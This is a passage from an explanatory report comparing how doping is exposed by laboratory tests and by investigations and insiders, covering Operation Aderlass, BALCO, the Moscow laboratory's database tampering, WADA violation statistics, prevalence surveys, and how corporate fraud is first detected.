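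The law helped the German and Austrian investigators more than it had helped the Spanish police. Germany had made doping a crime in 2015, and Austrian prosecutors could charge athletes with sports fraud. Athletes named in the inquiry therefore had reason to fear prosecution as well as a ban, and several confessed quickly. Two Austrian cyclists, Stefan Denifl and Georg Preidler, came forward within a week of the raids, although Preidler insisted that he had only had blood drawn and never used it. By 20 March, Bavarian prosecutors suspected 21 athletes.

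Schmidt's network used code names, as Fuentes's had. The German cyclist Danilo Hondo, who said he had paid €25,000 for a year's doping, was called "James Bond". But investigators had more evidence than the code names. At his trial in Munich in September 2020, Schmidt confessed to almost all of the 150 counts against him. Chat messages between two other cyclists, Pirmin Lang and Björn Thurau, exposed Thurau as a distributor as well as a user, and Germany's anti-doping agency suspended him for nine and a half years.

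In total the authorities charged 50 people from nine countries, and Austria's anti-doping agency suspended 16 athletes. Hauke and his teammate Dominik Baldauf received four-year bans less than five months after the arrests. Schmidt was sentenced to four years and ten months in prison, a far heavier penalty than anyone received in the Festina or Puerto cases. Some of the criminal cases were weaker than the sporting ones. Prosecutors dropped their case against the alpine skier Hannes Reichelt, who had denied everything, and an appeal court overturned Denifl's fraud conviction in 2021 even though he had partly confessed.

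Indirect evidence suggests that some of Schmidt's customers passed doping tests, though counting those tests would require each athlete's testing record. In November 2019 the UCI cited information from the Austrian investigation when it asked for new analyses of samples from 2016 and 2017, which would have been unnecessary if the first analyses had caught the riders. The raid also led Austria's agency to test closer to the start of competition in some sports, because the agency now knew when the transfusions took place.

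### Who can order a search

Each of these cases needed a state willing to search on its own territory, against some of its own interests. France sent police into hotels during its most popular sporting event, and Austria arrested its own skiers at championships it was hosting. Spain carried out the search but then kept the results from the bodies that could have used them. Neither WADA nor the UCI could have ordered any of the raids. Dick Pound, WADA's founding president, told Rouleur twenty years after Festina that police co-operation was essential and that testing had to start from intelligence about what athletes take and when.

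The same dependence applied in the United States, where federal agents raided BALCO, the laboratory that supplied star athletes with an undetectable steroid. The government they worked for had no stake in the business. Voet, Fuentes and Schmidt also worked for private teams or for themselves, and the governments that pursued them lost little beyond some national pride. When a government runs the hidden programme itself, its police will not raid it, and outsiders can inspect only what it agrees or is forced to open, as weapons inspectors have often found.

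## How insiders made laboratory evidence usable in the BALCO and Russian cases

A laboratory can fail to expose doping because its staff don't know which drug to look for, or because the people who run it hide what it finds. Until 2003, American laboratories could not detect a steroid that the Californian company BALCO supplied to star athletes, because they did not know to look for it. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory found signs of banned drugs in hundreds of samples but reported the samples as clean, under a scheme that Russian officials directed.

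In both cases, an insider made the laboratory evidence usable. In the BALCO case, a coach gave American chemists a trace of the steroid, so they knew what to look for. In the Russian case, an insider gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, which investigators used to check the version Russia later handed over as genuine.

### A steroid that no test looked for

BALCO, the Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative, was a sports supplement business near San Francisco. Its founder, Victor Conte, supplied athletes with EPO, growth hormone and a liquid steroid known as "the clear" (tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG). Patrick Arnold, a chemist in Illinois, had made the clear in secret, expecting that testers would probably miss a completely new compound.

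Laboratories screen urine for steroids with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures the masses of molecules and of the fragments they break into. Chemists look for the patterns of drugs they know about, and they can miss a compound that isn't on their list even when the sample contains plenty of it. Arnold started with gestrinone, a prescription drug for a gynaecological condition, and added four hydrogen atoms to each molecule. The result, THG, was a potent steroid that had never been sold as a medicine and that laboratories had no reason to look for. Testing a THG user more often made no difference, just as extra tests in 1999 would not have caught Armstrong using EPO.

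In the summer of 2003, USADA received a used syringe containing traces of an unknown substance. Trevor Graham, a sprint coach who had worked with the Olympic champion Marion Jones and the 100 metres world record holder Tim Montgomery, had sent it anonymously. USADA passed the syringe to Don Catlin, director of the Olympic laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. His group used mass spectrometry to work out the structure of the compound, THG, and chemists made more of it to compare with substances found in urine. Catlin used the resulting test on 550 samples that athletes had already given, and 20 contained THG.

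That is about 3.6%. Like other rates of positive tests, it does not measure how many athletes used the drug. The positives do show that testers had already collected urine containing THG and lacked only the knowledge of what to look for.

Graham's tip was useful because it included a syringe whose contents chemists could identify without trusting the sender. If he had only told USADA that sprinters were using an undetectable steroid, Catlin would have had nothing to analyse, and investigators had probably heard similar rumours before. The syringe didn't incriminate any particular athlete, so USADA also needed the urine samples.

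### What the tests and the raid each produced

Federal agents had been investigating BALCO since 2002, the year before Graham sent the syringe that some accounts credit with starting the entire investigation. The agents came from the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and traced BALCO's money. They raided its premises on 3 September 2003 and seized drugs and records.

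The laboratory work led to athletes being sanctioned for analytical violations because their samples contained THG. They included the British sprinter Dwain Chambers, the shot putter Kevin Toth, the middle-distance runner Regina Jacobs and the hammer throwers John McEwen and Melissa Price.

The raid and the questioning that followed exposed people whom years of drug tests had missed. USADA obtained documents from the federal case in 2004, after a Senate committee had asked for them. Kelli White, who had won the 100 and 200 metres at the 2003 world championships, accepted a two-year ban that year and agreed to help the agency. Montgomery had never tested positive for a steroid, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears most international doping appeals, banned him for two years in December 2005, relying on White's testimony that he had admitted using the clear. Jones did not admit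 until October 2007 that she had lied to federal agents about her drug use. She then gave back her five medals from the 2000 Olympics.

The criminal penalties for the suppliers were light. Conte served four months in prison, while Arnold and Greg Anderson, a trainer who distributed the drugs, served three months each. Baseball players faced even lighter consequences. Jason Giambi told a grand jury in December 2003 that he had used steroids, but he had never failed a drug test and Major League Baseball did not punish him.

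The federal agents might well have exposed THG on their own, since the raid gave them access to BALCO's supplies. But they would have done so months later, and some of the 20 positives might have been lost, because laboratories eventually throw away negative samples they do not expect to re-test. With only the syringe, USADA would still have caught the athletes with THG in their stored urine, but it would have had little evidence against Montgomery or Jones. Each investigation produced sanctions that the other probably could not have.

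### A laboratory that concealed its positives

The Russian scandal began with Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, and his wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner. From 2010, Vitaly repeatedly told WADA officials that his colleagues were helping athletes to dope. Yuliya had received a two-year ban in 2013 because of abnormal values in her biological passport. She secretly recorded coaches and athletes talking about drugs.

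WADA had no power to open its own investigations until a revised Code took effect in 2015, and Stepanov's messages led to no action against Russia for years. The couple eventually took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which made the scheme public in December 2014, as Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* recounts. WADA then appointed a commission under Dick Pound, which reported in November 2015 that cheating was widespread in Russian athletics, and WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation.

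Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the laboratory, resigned and moved to the United States. In May 2016 he described a state doping programme to the New York Times. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who had served on Pound's commission, to investigate his claims. McLaren delivered two reports that year and concluded that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the scheme with help from the FSB, the security service.

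The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the award in a later case about the laboratory's data, summarises the method McLaren called "disappearing positives". The laboratory screened each Russian athlete's sample in the ordinary way. Sample bottles carry a number instead of a name, so that the chemists don't know whose urine they are testing. If the screening pointed to a banned drug, a go-between gave the number to RUSADA and learned the athlete's name. The name went to the deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, who decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he did, the laboratory stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and then falsified the result in its own database.

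At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials instead passed sample bottles at night through a hole in the laboratory wall into a neighbouring room, opened them and replaced the urine with clean urine from the same athlete. In a legal note on the case, WADA (2021) described the swapping as also a way to protect the false reports, because a re-test of the original urine would have exposed them.

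In the disappearing-positives scheme, the tests usually flagged doped samples, and the failure lay with the people who decided which results to report. A more sensitive instrument in Moscow would only have given Nagornykh more positives to report or conceal. WADA could not detect the problem in its own statistics because concealed positives were indistinguishable from clean samples.

Rodchenkov explained how the scheme worked, but he had helped run it and had obvious reasons to shift the blame. McLaren asked for the laboratory's computer records but could not get them. The Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers directly to the Russian president, had sealed off the stored samples for a criminal inquiry.

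### Two copies of one database

The laboratory recorded its results in a Laboratory Information Management System, or LIMS. In October 2017 an insider gave WADA a copy of the entries for samples taken between January 2012 and August 2015. The arbitrators did not name the person, and WADA withheld some of the files to protect a confidential witness.

The copy contained many presumptive positives, which are initial screening results that a laboratory must confirm with a more specific analysis. The Moscow laboratory had neither confirmed these nor reported them to WADA. Whoever falsified the database had evidently missed some traces. The entries supported Rodchenkov's account, but most were not enough to ban anyone, because an unconfirmed result may not indicate doping. WADA needed the raw measurements behind them and, where possible, the urine samples.

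WADA made access to the Moscow laboratory's data and stored samples a condition of lifting RUSADA's suspension. Russian officials replied that they could not release samples that were evidence in a criminal case. The stalemate lasted until September 2018, when WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia provide an authentic copy of the data by the end of the year. A WADA team flew to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on terms. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019. In April Russia also sent 2,262 stored samples.

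WADA's investigators and forensic experts from the University of Lausanne could now compare the insider's copy of the records with the official one. They found that the official copy lacked hundreds of presumptive positives that were in the insider's, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA seeking four-year ban for Russia*. Someone had also deleted or altered the underlying measurements.

To find out when this had happened, the experts recovered two deleted back-ups of the database, dated 6 and 9 January 2019. WADA told the arbitrators that the earlier back-up matched the insider's copy and still contained the incriminating results, while the later one matched the official copy, which lacked them. On that evidence, someone had removed the results in the few days before the second team arrived.

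Three examples show what the changes did. Laboratories measure the ratio of testosterone to a related natural hormone because injecting testosterone raises it. In one female track and field athlete's record, a ratio above 4 to 1, high enough to require further investigation, had become 2.3 to 1. A curler's record no longer showed a ratio above 7 to 1, and a skater's no longer showed a confirmed finding of furosemide, a drug that increases urine output and can hide other drugs.

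The experts also reconstructed much of what the laboratory's system administrator had done. On 17 December, the day the first team landed, he set the system's clock back to November 2015, and someone edited database files while the clock was wrong. He deleted more than 450 back-ups and overwrote the empty space on the disk with zeros, which made deleted files there unrecoverable. He then set the clock to August 2015, when Rodchenkov was still in charge, and wiped a second disk. Between 1 and 9 January, nearly 20,000 more files and folders disappeared from the laboratory's computers.

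On 8 January he set the clock to May 2015 and replaced the database with another version, which made it look as though that version had been there all along. When he tried to restore the correct date, he confused the day with the month and set the system to 1 August 2019, more than six months in the future. On 16 January, while WADA's team was still in the building copying data, he changed the date on a second server and overwrote the free space on one of its disks.

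### Planted messages and Russia's explanation

Russia claimed instead that Rodchenkov had run a private extortion racket, in which he and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, made clean samples look dirty and demanded money from athletes to fix the results. The Investigative Committee made this argument first, according to Sports Integrity Initiative (2021). In August 2019, Russian forensic experts drew WADA's attention to internal messages in the official database that seemed to prove it.

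Three messages differed between the insider's copy and the official one, ten appeared only in the official copy, and 25 appeared only in the insider's. In the insider's copy, for example, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who was in charge of receiving samples, sent Sobolevsky a message in June 2013 that read only "OK". In the official copy, the message with the same number and time came from Rodchenkov and told Sobolevsky to deal with some files according to "the scheme" and take his bonus home. Several of the messages missing from the official copy implicated Kudryavtsev, who had testified against Rodchenkov in other cases. In one, he asked a colleague to put a false time in the record of who had handled a sample. Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) published WADA's conclusion that someone in the laboratory had planted the incriminating messages between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

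Comparing records in this way can work even when the insider's copy is incomplete. Suppose an official changes 300 entries in a large database, and investigators hold a copy of 1% of it, chosen at random. The chance that their part includes at least one of the changed entries is

1 − (0.99)^300

or about 95%. The official can escape this only by learning which entries the investigators have and leaving those alone. An inspector with a leaked copy of a data centre's logs could check its declared computing records in the same way.

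But a mismatch between two copies proves only that someone changed one of them. RUSADA relied on this point in the arbitration, where its expert, Paul Wang, argued that WADA had assumed the insider's copy was genuine without being able to verify its origin or how it had been stored. The objection was reasonable, because an insider with a grudge could doctor a database before leaking it, and Rodchenkov's side had at least as much interest in the contents as Russia's did.

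Evidence from Russia's own computers helped to settle the matter. The experts recovered deleted logs from the official disks, which matched the insider's version of the three altered messages. The log entry for the June 2013 message still contained the word "OK". The forger had also given two of the altered messages new times that did not fit their numbers, which the system assigned in the order that staff sent messages.

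RUSADA did not deny that the administrator had changed dates and deleted files, but said that he had been keeping an unstable system running and that nothing he did affected the test results. Some details are hard to reconcile with this. The Russian side said he had deleted the 450 back-ups to free up space, but about 93% of the disk was already empty. It described the mass deletion in January as an annual clean-up, but the experts found no sign of one in earlier years. On the eve of the hearing in November 2020, RUSADA said that the administrator had severe pneumonia, and he did not testify.

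The arbitrators found that the tampering was deliberate and called the planting of messages "breathtaking in its audacity". They noted that the tampering took place in a laboratory that was officially a crime scene under the Investigative Committee's supervision. They also held that WADA had proved enough of the tampering from traces on the official disks, without the insider's copy. They accepted some of the changes to the messages based on recovered files alone and used the insider's copy to corroborate the rest. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings on tampering as "flawed and one-sided" but did not challenge the award.

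The proof that Russia had tampered with the data therefore did not depend on the insider's copy, though the case as a whole may have. WADA demanded the official data after receiving the copy, which showed that unreported positives existed and roughly what the official database should contain. Without it, the forensic experts might still have noticed the wrong dates and missing back-ups, but they would have known much less about what had disappeared.

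### What the tampering cost and what survived

The arbitrators concluded that the full number of cheats can never be known, according to an AP story carried by CJME. They ordered RUSADA to do everything it could to find the authentic data. Athletics Illustrated reported that RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the Moscow laboratory's data.

WADA's figures give a rough idea of how many cases ended without a sanction, though they don't separate the effects of tampering from other causes. In 2023, WADA counted 203 sanctioned athletes, another 73 who had been charged and 182 cases still under investigation, for a total of 458. By the end of April 2026, 291 athletes had received a sanction and four cases were awaiting judgment, so about 160 of the original cases had apparently been dropped. Some of those athletes were probably clean, because a presumptive positive can have an innocent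 explanation. Others may have doped and escaped sanction because the raw data or the urine was gone.

Investigators rebuilt many of the remaining cases from several kinds of evidence. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* credits WADA with recovering large amounts of manipulated or deleted data. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026) describes how the unit, which prosecutes doping cases for World Athletics, compared the database with McLaren's evidence and re-analysed stored samples where that could help. The unit won 66 cases. The runner Tatyana Tomashova finished fourth in the 1,500 metres at the 2012 Olympics and moved up to a medal after two of the women ahead of her were disqualified for doping. The database then showed that she had doped too, and she received a ten-year ban for a second violation.

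Some of the unit's cases did not need the Moscow database. In 2017 it brought its first case, against the triple jumper Anna Pyatykh, using McLaren's evidence and a new test of her urine from the 2007 world championships, which found traces of a steroid. The laboratory result again came from testing old urine with better information about where to look.

On 30 April 2026 WADA announced the outcome of Operation LIMS, its investigation based on the data and samples from Moscow. Dawn (2026) reports 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes, 11 of whom were sanctioned twice for separate violations. Weightlifting accounted for 107 and athletics for 93. The athletics figure is higher than 66 partly because it includes para-athletes, and other anti-doping bodies probably brought some of the cases. The total covers sanctions over several years, so it isn't comparable to a single year's count of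 doping violations.

WADA's president, Witold Bańka, used the announcement to defend the 2018 decision to reinstate RUSADA, which many people had criticised as a surrender. He said that WADA would never have obtained the critical evidence from Moscow without the reinstatement. This is plausible for cases that depended on raw data or stored urine, since Russia had refused to release them for years and WADA could not send in the police. The deal also gave Russian officials nearly four months to alter the records before WADA copied them. WADA could better accept that risk because it already had a copy that the officials could not reach.

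The count has since risen a little. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced sanctions against four Russian rowers based on the Moscow data. They may be the four athletes whose cases were still open in April.

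## How many dopers are caught by tests and how many by investigation

The investigations of Armstrong, Festina, BALCO and the Moscow laboratory led to several hundred sanctions over more than two decades. In 2018 alone, anti-doping authorities around the world confirmed 1,923 violations, of which 1,640, about 85%, rested on a positive test (WADA, 2020). Laboratories therefore supply the proof far more often than witnesses or police do. But some of the other 283 cases also began with testing, and the figures leave out the many dopers who were never caught.

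### WADA's yearly counts

WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violation (ADRV) Report* (2023) gives the split for 2020. SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* gives the totals for 2021 to 2023, but not a worldwide split.

| Year | Analytical | Non-analytical | Total | Non-analytical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,640 | 283 | 1,923 | 15% |
| 2019 | 1,537 | 377 | 1,914 | 20% |
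| 2020 | 672 | 263 | 935 | 28% |
| 2021 | – | – | 1,375 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 1,672 | – |
| 2023 | – | – | 2,005 | – |

SwimSwam calls the 2,005 cases in 2023 "sanctions" and doesn't make clear whether they include non-analytical violations, but they probably do. Laboratories reported 2,301 positives that year, so if all 2,005 cases rested on positive tests, 87% of positives would have ended in a sanction. That seems too high, because in 2019 and 2020 between a fifth and a quarter of positives involved athletes who had a medical reason or no case to answer. The ten countries with the most violations in 2023 had 188 non-analytical ones in total, so if the 2,005 cases include both kinds, at least 9% were non-analytical.

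The non-analytical share rose to 28% in 2020 even though non-analytical violations fell by 30%, because analytical violations fell by 56%. The pandemic stopped most competitions that year, and the number of samples fell by 46%. The 2019 share is probably a little too high, because 544 positives were still pending when WADA compiled the figures. If those cases ended in sanctions as often as the settled ones, the 2019 share would drop from 20% to about 16%.

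The balance also varies widely between countries. In 2023 India had 217 analytical violations and five non-analytical ones, while Italy had 63 and 46. Doping is a crime in Italy and the police investigate it, which may explain much of the difference. Russia had 109 analytical violations and 100 non-analytical ones. SwimSwam attributes most of the non-analytical ones to the Moscow laboratory's data, which concerned doping between 2011 and 2015. A yearly count can therefore include offences that are a decade old.

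### Refusals, missed tests and tips

The testing programme could have uncovered many of the 263 non-analytical violations recorded for 2020 without an informant. WADA's breakdown for that year lists 79 athlete violations for evading or refusing a test and 24 for repeated missed tests or faulty whereabouts filings. Another nine came directly from abnormal blood values in the biological passport. WADA's announcement of the figures nevertheless attributed all 263 to "investigations and evidence-based intelligence".

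In 2024, all 251 tests by Luxembourg's national anti-doping agency came back negative, but the agency suspended two people for breaking the whereabouts rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *ALAD Reports 100% Negative Anti-Doping Results in 2024*.

These categories allow a rough correction. The 263 cases in 2020 included a total of 112 refusals, whereabouts failures and passport findings. One case can fall under several headings, so these involved at most 112 cases. That leaves at least 151 cases that involved none of the three, or 16% of all violations that year. The same subtraction for 2019 leaves at least 234 cases, or 12%.

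Investigators didn't necessarily find all of those either, since they include tampering, which a tester may notice while an athlete is giving a sample. But the analytical column includes athletes whom agencies tested because of a tip, and WADA does not count these separately. If tips often direct the testers, the share of cases that depended on an informant or investigator could be well above 16%.

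The counts also reflect where agencies spend their money, since an agency that puts most of its budget into tests should expect most of its cases to come from them. In 2024 the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) spent about $4.5 million on its testing programme and $0.3 million on investigations and intelligence. These figures exaggerate the gap, because they exclude another $4.6 million in staff costs, and salaries are probably a large part of what an investigation costs.

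Most doping tests find nothing. Laboratories reported positives in 0.65% of samples in 2021 and 0.77% in 2022, according to WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures*. Sport Ireland carried out 2,029 tests in 2024 and reported one violation, which came from an event the year before. The Irish Times' *Sport Ireland carried out 2,029 anti-doping tests in 2024* (2025) put the overall cost at just under €3 million.

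Tips don't clearly catch more dopers per report than tests do per sample. UK Anti-Doping recorded 185 reports and two charges in 2025. If both charges came from that year's reports, about one report in 90 led to a charge, which is not far from the share of samples that test positive. The comparison is rough because a report may lead to a charge years later, or may prompt an agency to test someone whose case is then counted as caught by testing. A report also costs much less to receive than a sample costs to collect and analyse, although checking it can be expensive.

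The International Testing Agency (ITA) runs anti-doping programmes for more than 75 federations and event organisers. In 2024 it collected more than 44,400 samples and processed 532 potential violations, and reports through its confidential platform rose 68%. The rise suggests that more people are willing to report doping, but it does not show how many reports there were or how often they led to cases.

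### Asking athletes whether they dope

To work out what proportion of dopers get caught, researchers need to know how many athletes dope as well as how many violations are recorded. They usually estimate the prevalence of doping by asking athletes, but an athlete who admits to it could lose their career if the answer got out.

A randomised-response survey protects the athlete by mixing the doping question with a harmless one. Researchers used this method in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of the month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used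 a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and did not know which question it answered.

They could still estimate the total. Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 550 answer "yes". About a third of them, 400, should have received the birthday question, and about half of those, 200, should have said "yes" to it. That leaves 350 "yes" answers from the 800 athletes who received the doping question, or about 44%. In symbols, if π is the share who doped, the expected share of "yes" answers is

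(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π)

The researchers know everything in this expression except π, so they can solve for it. A "yes" does not prove that the person who gave it has doped.

In Daegu, the method gave an estimate that 43.6% of athletes had doped in the past year, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. At the Pan-Arab Games in Doha later that year, the estimate was 57.1%. The researchers tested how much different kinds of dishonest or careless answers could have changed the results, and concluded that at least 30% of the athletes in Daegu and 45% in Doha had doped. Only 0.5% of the drug tests in Daegu were positive.

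The estimate depends on athletes following the instructions. If only 10% have doped but 30% of all athletes don't read the screen properly and press "yes" or "no" at random, the formula would give 22%, because random answers contain more "yes" responses than honest ones would. Dopers who lie lower the estimate.

### The dispute over the 2011 figures

The researchers also gave athletes in Daegu a second survey. It listed four harmless statements about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many of the five were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so a group with no dopers should report an average of two true statements. The excess over two gives the share who doped. But the average in Daegu was about 1.8, which implied a negative share of dopers.

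Many athletes must therefore have reported too few true statements. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) assumed that some had ignored the instructions and picked a low number at random. On that assumption, they estimated that about 32% of the athletes in Daegu had done so and that 21.2% had doped (confidence interval 9.7% to 32.7%). Their doping estimate for Doha was 10.6%.

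Later publications have described this as a re-analysis that lowered the original figures. Ulrich and colleagues object that Petróczi's group analysed the second survey, not the answers behind the 43.6%. They add that the totals may also be low because athletes had to keep a running count in their heads and forgot some true statements, as well as deliberately leaving some out. If athletes missed about a quarter of the true statements, the same Daegu answers imply that at least 36.7% had doped.

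The best evidence for their side comes from a question about vitamins and other dietary supplements. The second survey implied that only 8.6% of athletes in Doha had used them in the past year, while the first survey gave about 70%, in line with other research on elite athletes. A method that misses most supplement users may well miss most dopers too. But the alternative model isn't clearly right either, since it fits the Daegu answers worse than the model it is meant to replace.

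Petróczi and colleagues point out that most indirect surveys of elite athletes have put doping between 0 and 25%. Ulrich's group replies that many of those surveys covered national or regional events, where doping may be less common. When a later study used two survey methods on the same participants, one gave 55.4% and the other 12.8%, so the choice of method alone can change the estimate fourfold. The true share of athletes at Daegu who had doped could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nearly half.

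Even a tenth is about 20 times the share of positive tests. The gap suggests that the tests in Daegu missed most of the athletes who had doped that year. It doesn't mean the tests caught only one doper in 20, because the survey covered a whole year and a urine test may cover only a few days.

### Other surveys, and a ratio to avoid

Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) surveyed American athletes in 2020 for *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* and got usable answers from 1,398 of the 2,616 they invited. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something prohibited in the past 12 months without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common admission was using cannabis or related substances around competition (4.2%). Only 2.9% reported using anything from the categories that include drugs or methods used mainly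 for doping, such as steroids and transfusions.

When so few athletes admit doping, a small number of mistaken answers can distort the results. For example, 1.1% said they had used steroids or similar drugs, but only 0.1% also reported use when later asked how often. Dishonesty may be a larger problem. In an earlier German study that Petróczi and colleagues describe, 0.2% of elite athletes admitted doping when researchers asked directly, compared with 6.8% when they used a randomised method.

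In 2021, 32 of the 3,229 American athletes USADA had tested received sanctions, or about 1%. This and the survey figure are both yearly rates for similar groups of athletes, so they are easier to compare than most. They suggest that testing and investigation together catch a minority of users, but the figures come from different years, and some sanctioned athletes may not have taken the drug knowingly.

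*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. An estimated 22.6% of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had doped at some point in their lives, compared with 12.7% in studies of a single sport. Estimates for the past year ranged from 8.7% to 15.5%, and both the lowest and the highest came from recreational athletes. The studies used different definitions of doping and several kinds of survey, so the averages are only a rough guide to any particular sport.

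Tests may catch a much larger share of dopers than the one in 20 found by dividing the 1% or so of samples that test positive by the 22.6% of athletes who admit doping, because some of those athletes may not have been doping in the year they were tested. Suppose 1,000 athletes each compete for ten years, and 200 of them dope for one year each. About 20 are then doping in any given year. If tests catch ten of those, 1% of the athletes test positive that year. Dividing 1% by the 20% who ever dope gives 5%, although the tests caught half of the athletes who were doping that year.

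The two figures also use different units, since the laboratory figure is a share of samples and the survey figure is a share of people. One athlete may give many samples a year, and Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* notes that several findings can belong to the same athlete.

### Old Olympic samples and new chemistry

Some dopers pass every test at the time and are caught years later, when their stored samples are tested again. Before the 2016 Olympics, the International Olympic Committee began re-analysing urine from the 2008 and 2012 Games. By then, chemists had identified breakdown products of certain steroids that stay in the body much longer than the traces laboratories had looked for before. Laboratories could therefore detect steroids taken longer before the sample was given. The re-analysis exposed more than 100 athletes, many of them weightlifters, and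 dozens of them lost their medals.

These athletes were caught mainly because of better chemistry. Nobody had to inform on them individually, and testers had collected the samples years before. But the committee chose many of the samples to retest using intelligence and by targeting athletes likely to compete in 2016, so people still helped to direct the search. Rodchenkov and Sobolevsky, of the Moscow laboratory, had helped to develop the method for detecting one of the steroids.

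Storing samples gives testers a second chance to catch dopers, and athletes cannot plan for it because nobody knows what a laboratory will be able to detect in eight years. But the 2008 and 2012 dopers kept their medals for years, and honest competitors missed the ceremony and much of the money. Re-analysis also cannot help if nobody took a sample at the right time.

WADA's yearly counts leave most of this out. The analytical column covers samples collected in the year of the report, and the series begins in 2013, so it should not include the violations from Beijing 2008 and London 2012. The table understates what laboratories have found to that extent.

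### Why the famous cases mislead

A doping case becomes a scandal partly because the athlete had seemed clean. If a test catches a little-known weightlifter in his first season, there is no long deception to uncover and no reason to write a book about it. Bodybuilding, powerlifting and weightlifting produced 206 of the 672 analytical violations in WADA's 2020 count, and few people outside those sports could name any of the athletes.

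This selection can make the source that catches fewer dopers appear to catch more. Imagine that tests catch 1,600 dopers and investigators catch 300. Most of the test cases involve minor athletes, so only one in 320 becomes famous, compared with one in 15 of the investigators' cases. The public then hears of five cases that began with a test and 20 that began with an investigation. Investigators account for 80% of the famous cases but only 16% of all cases.

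Tests have also produced famous cases. The Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson won the 100 metres at the 1988 Olympics and lost the title within days because he tested positive for a steroid. He was already one of the best-known athletes in the world, so his case would have been a scandal even without years of passed tests before it.

The selection effect is a good reason not to estimate the investigators' share from famous cases, but one well-documented case such as Armstrong's is enough to show that a well-advised athlete can pass tests for years. The violation count cannot show this because it includes only people who were caught. Nobody knows how many others did the same and never had a teammate who talked. Researchers who study corporate fraud have the same problem with undiscovered frauds.

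Investigators also probably could not replace the tests. Journalists and police would probably never have looked into most of the athletes who test positive each year. If agencies stopped testing, they would lose many of these cases, along with the refusals and missed tests that now count as non-analytical violations.

### What a count of violations leaves out

WADA counts a teenager who took one steroid the same as a doctor who supplied a national team. Its 2020 count included 25 coaches, doctors and other support staff. The most common charge against them was complicity, which means helping someone else dope or cover it up. Others had given athletes drugs or trafficked in them.

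Catching such people may prevent more doping than catching one of their customers. Austrian and German investigators closed a blood-doping service with customers in several countries by stopping just one doctor, Mark Schmidt. But some suppliers have rivals who can take over their clients, so the number of athletes linked to a doctor overstates how much doping his arrest prevents.

Testing also deters athletes who would otherwise dope, which lowers the number of positives. If 40% of the athletes in a sport of 1,000 would dope without tests, and the prospect of testing cuts this to 10%, testing prevents 300 people from doping. If the tests then catch ten of the remaining 100, the violation count includes only those ten. A programme that deterred everybody would produce no positives, so anyone judging it by positives alone would think it a waste of money.

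These numbers are invented, and the real size of the effect is hard to measure because almost every elite sport now has some testing. There are signs that athletes take the risk seriously. One athlete in the American survey was "constantly afraid of taking anything", including common painkillers and eye drops, in case it caused a positive test. That is only one person's comment, and it describes a fear of ordinary medicines rather than a decision not to dope. Better evidence comes from Armstrong, Hamilton and their teammates, who changed their methods when they heard that an EPO test was coming.

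The athletes kept doping, so the new test only deterred them from using one method. But transfusions needed more helpers and equipment than EPO injections, so there were more people who might talk and more objects that police might find. The tests made the simpler methods riskier, which probably helped to create the stores of labelled blood that police later seized in Madrid and Erfurt.

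## Who exposes corporate fraud

Tips uncover more workplace frauds than any other source. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated and records how each fraud first came to light, not how it was proved. Tips gave the first alert in 43% of cases, internal audit in 15%, management review in 13%, automated monitoring of transactions or data in 3%, and external audit in 2%.

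The other main count covers large companies that mislead their investors. Employees still come first among outside and unofficial detectors, but they account for only 17% of cases, and journalists, short sellers and stock analysts are close behind.

### Theft and bribery at work

About 90% of the ACFE's cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the organisation's assets, for instance by billing it through a company the employee secretly owned. Corruption featured in 45% and false financial statements in only 6%. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone noticed and cost $104,000.

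Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employee tips therefore started roughly 24% of all the cases. The 43% of cases that began with a tip overstates what insiders contribute, because a customer who complains about a strange invoice is often a victim who knows nothing about the scheme.

Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. This leaves out undetected frauds, smaller ones, and cases in which the culprit stayed unknown. The last exclusion probably raises the share of cases credited to tips, because informants can often name the culprit, which is usually impossible from a statistical anomaly. If software blocks a false payment before the money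 leaves the bank, there may be no case to report.

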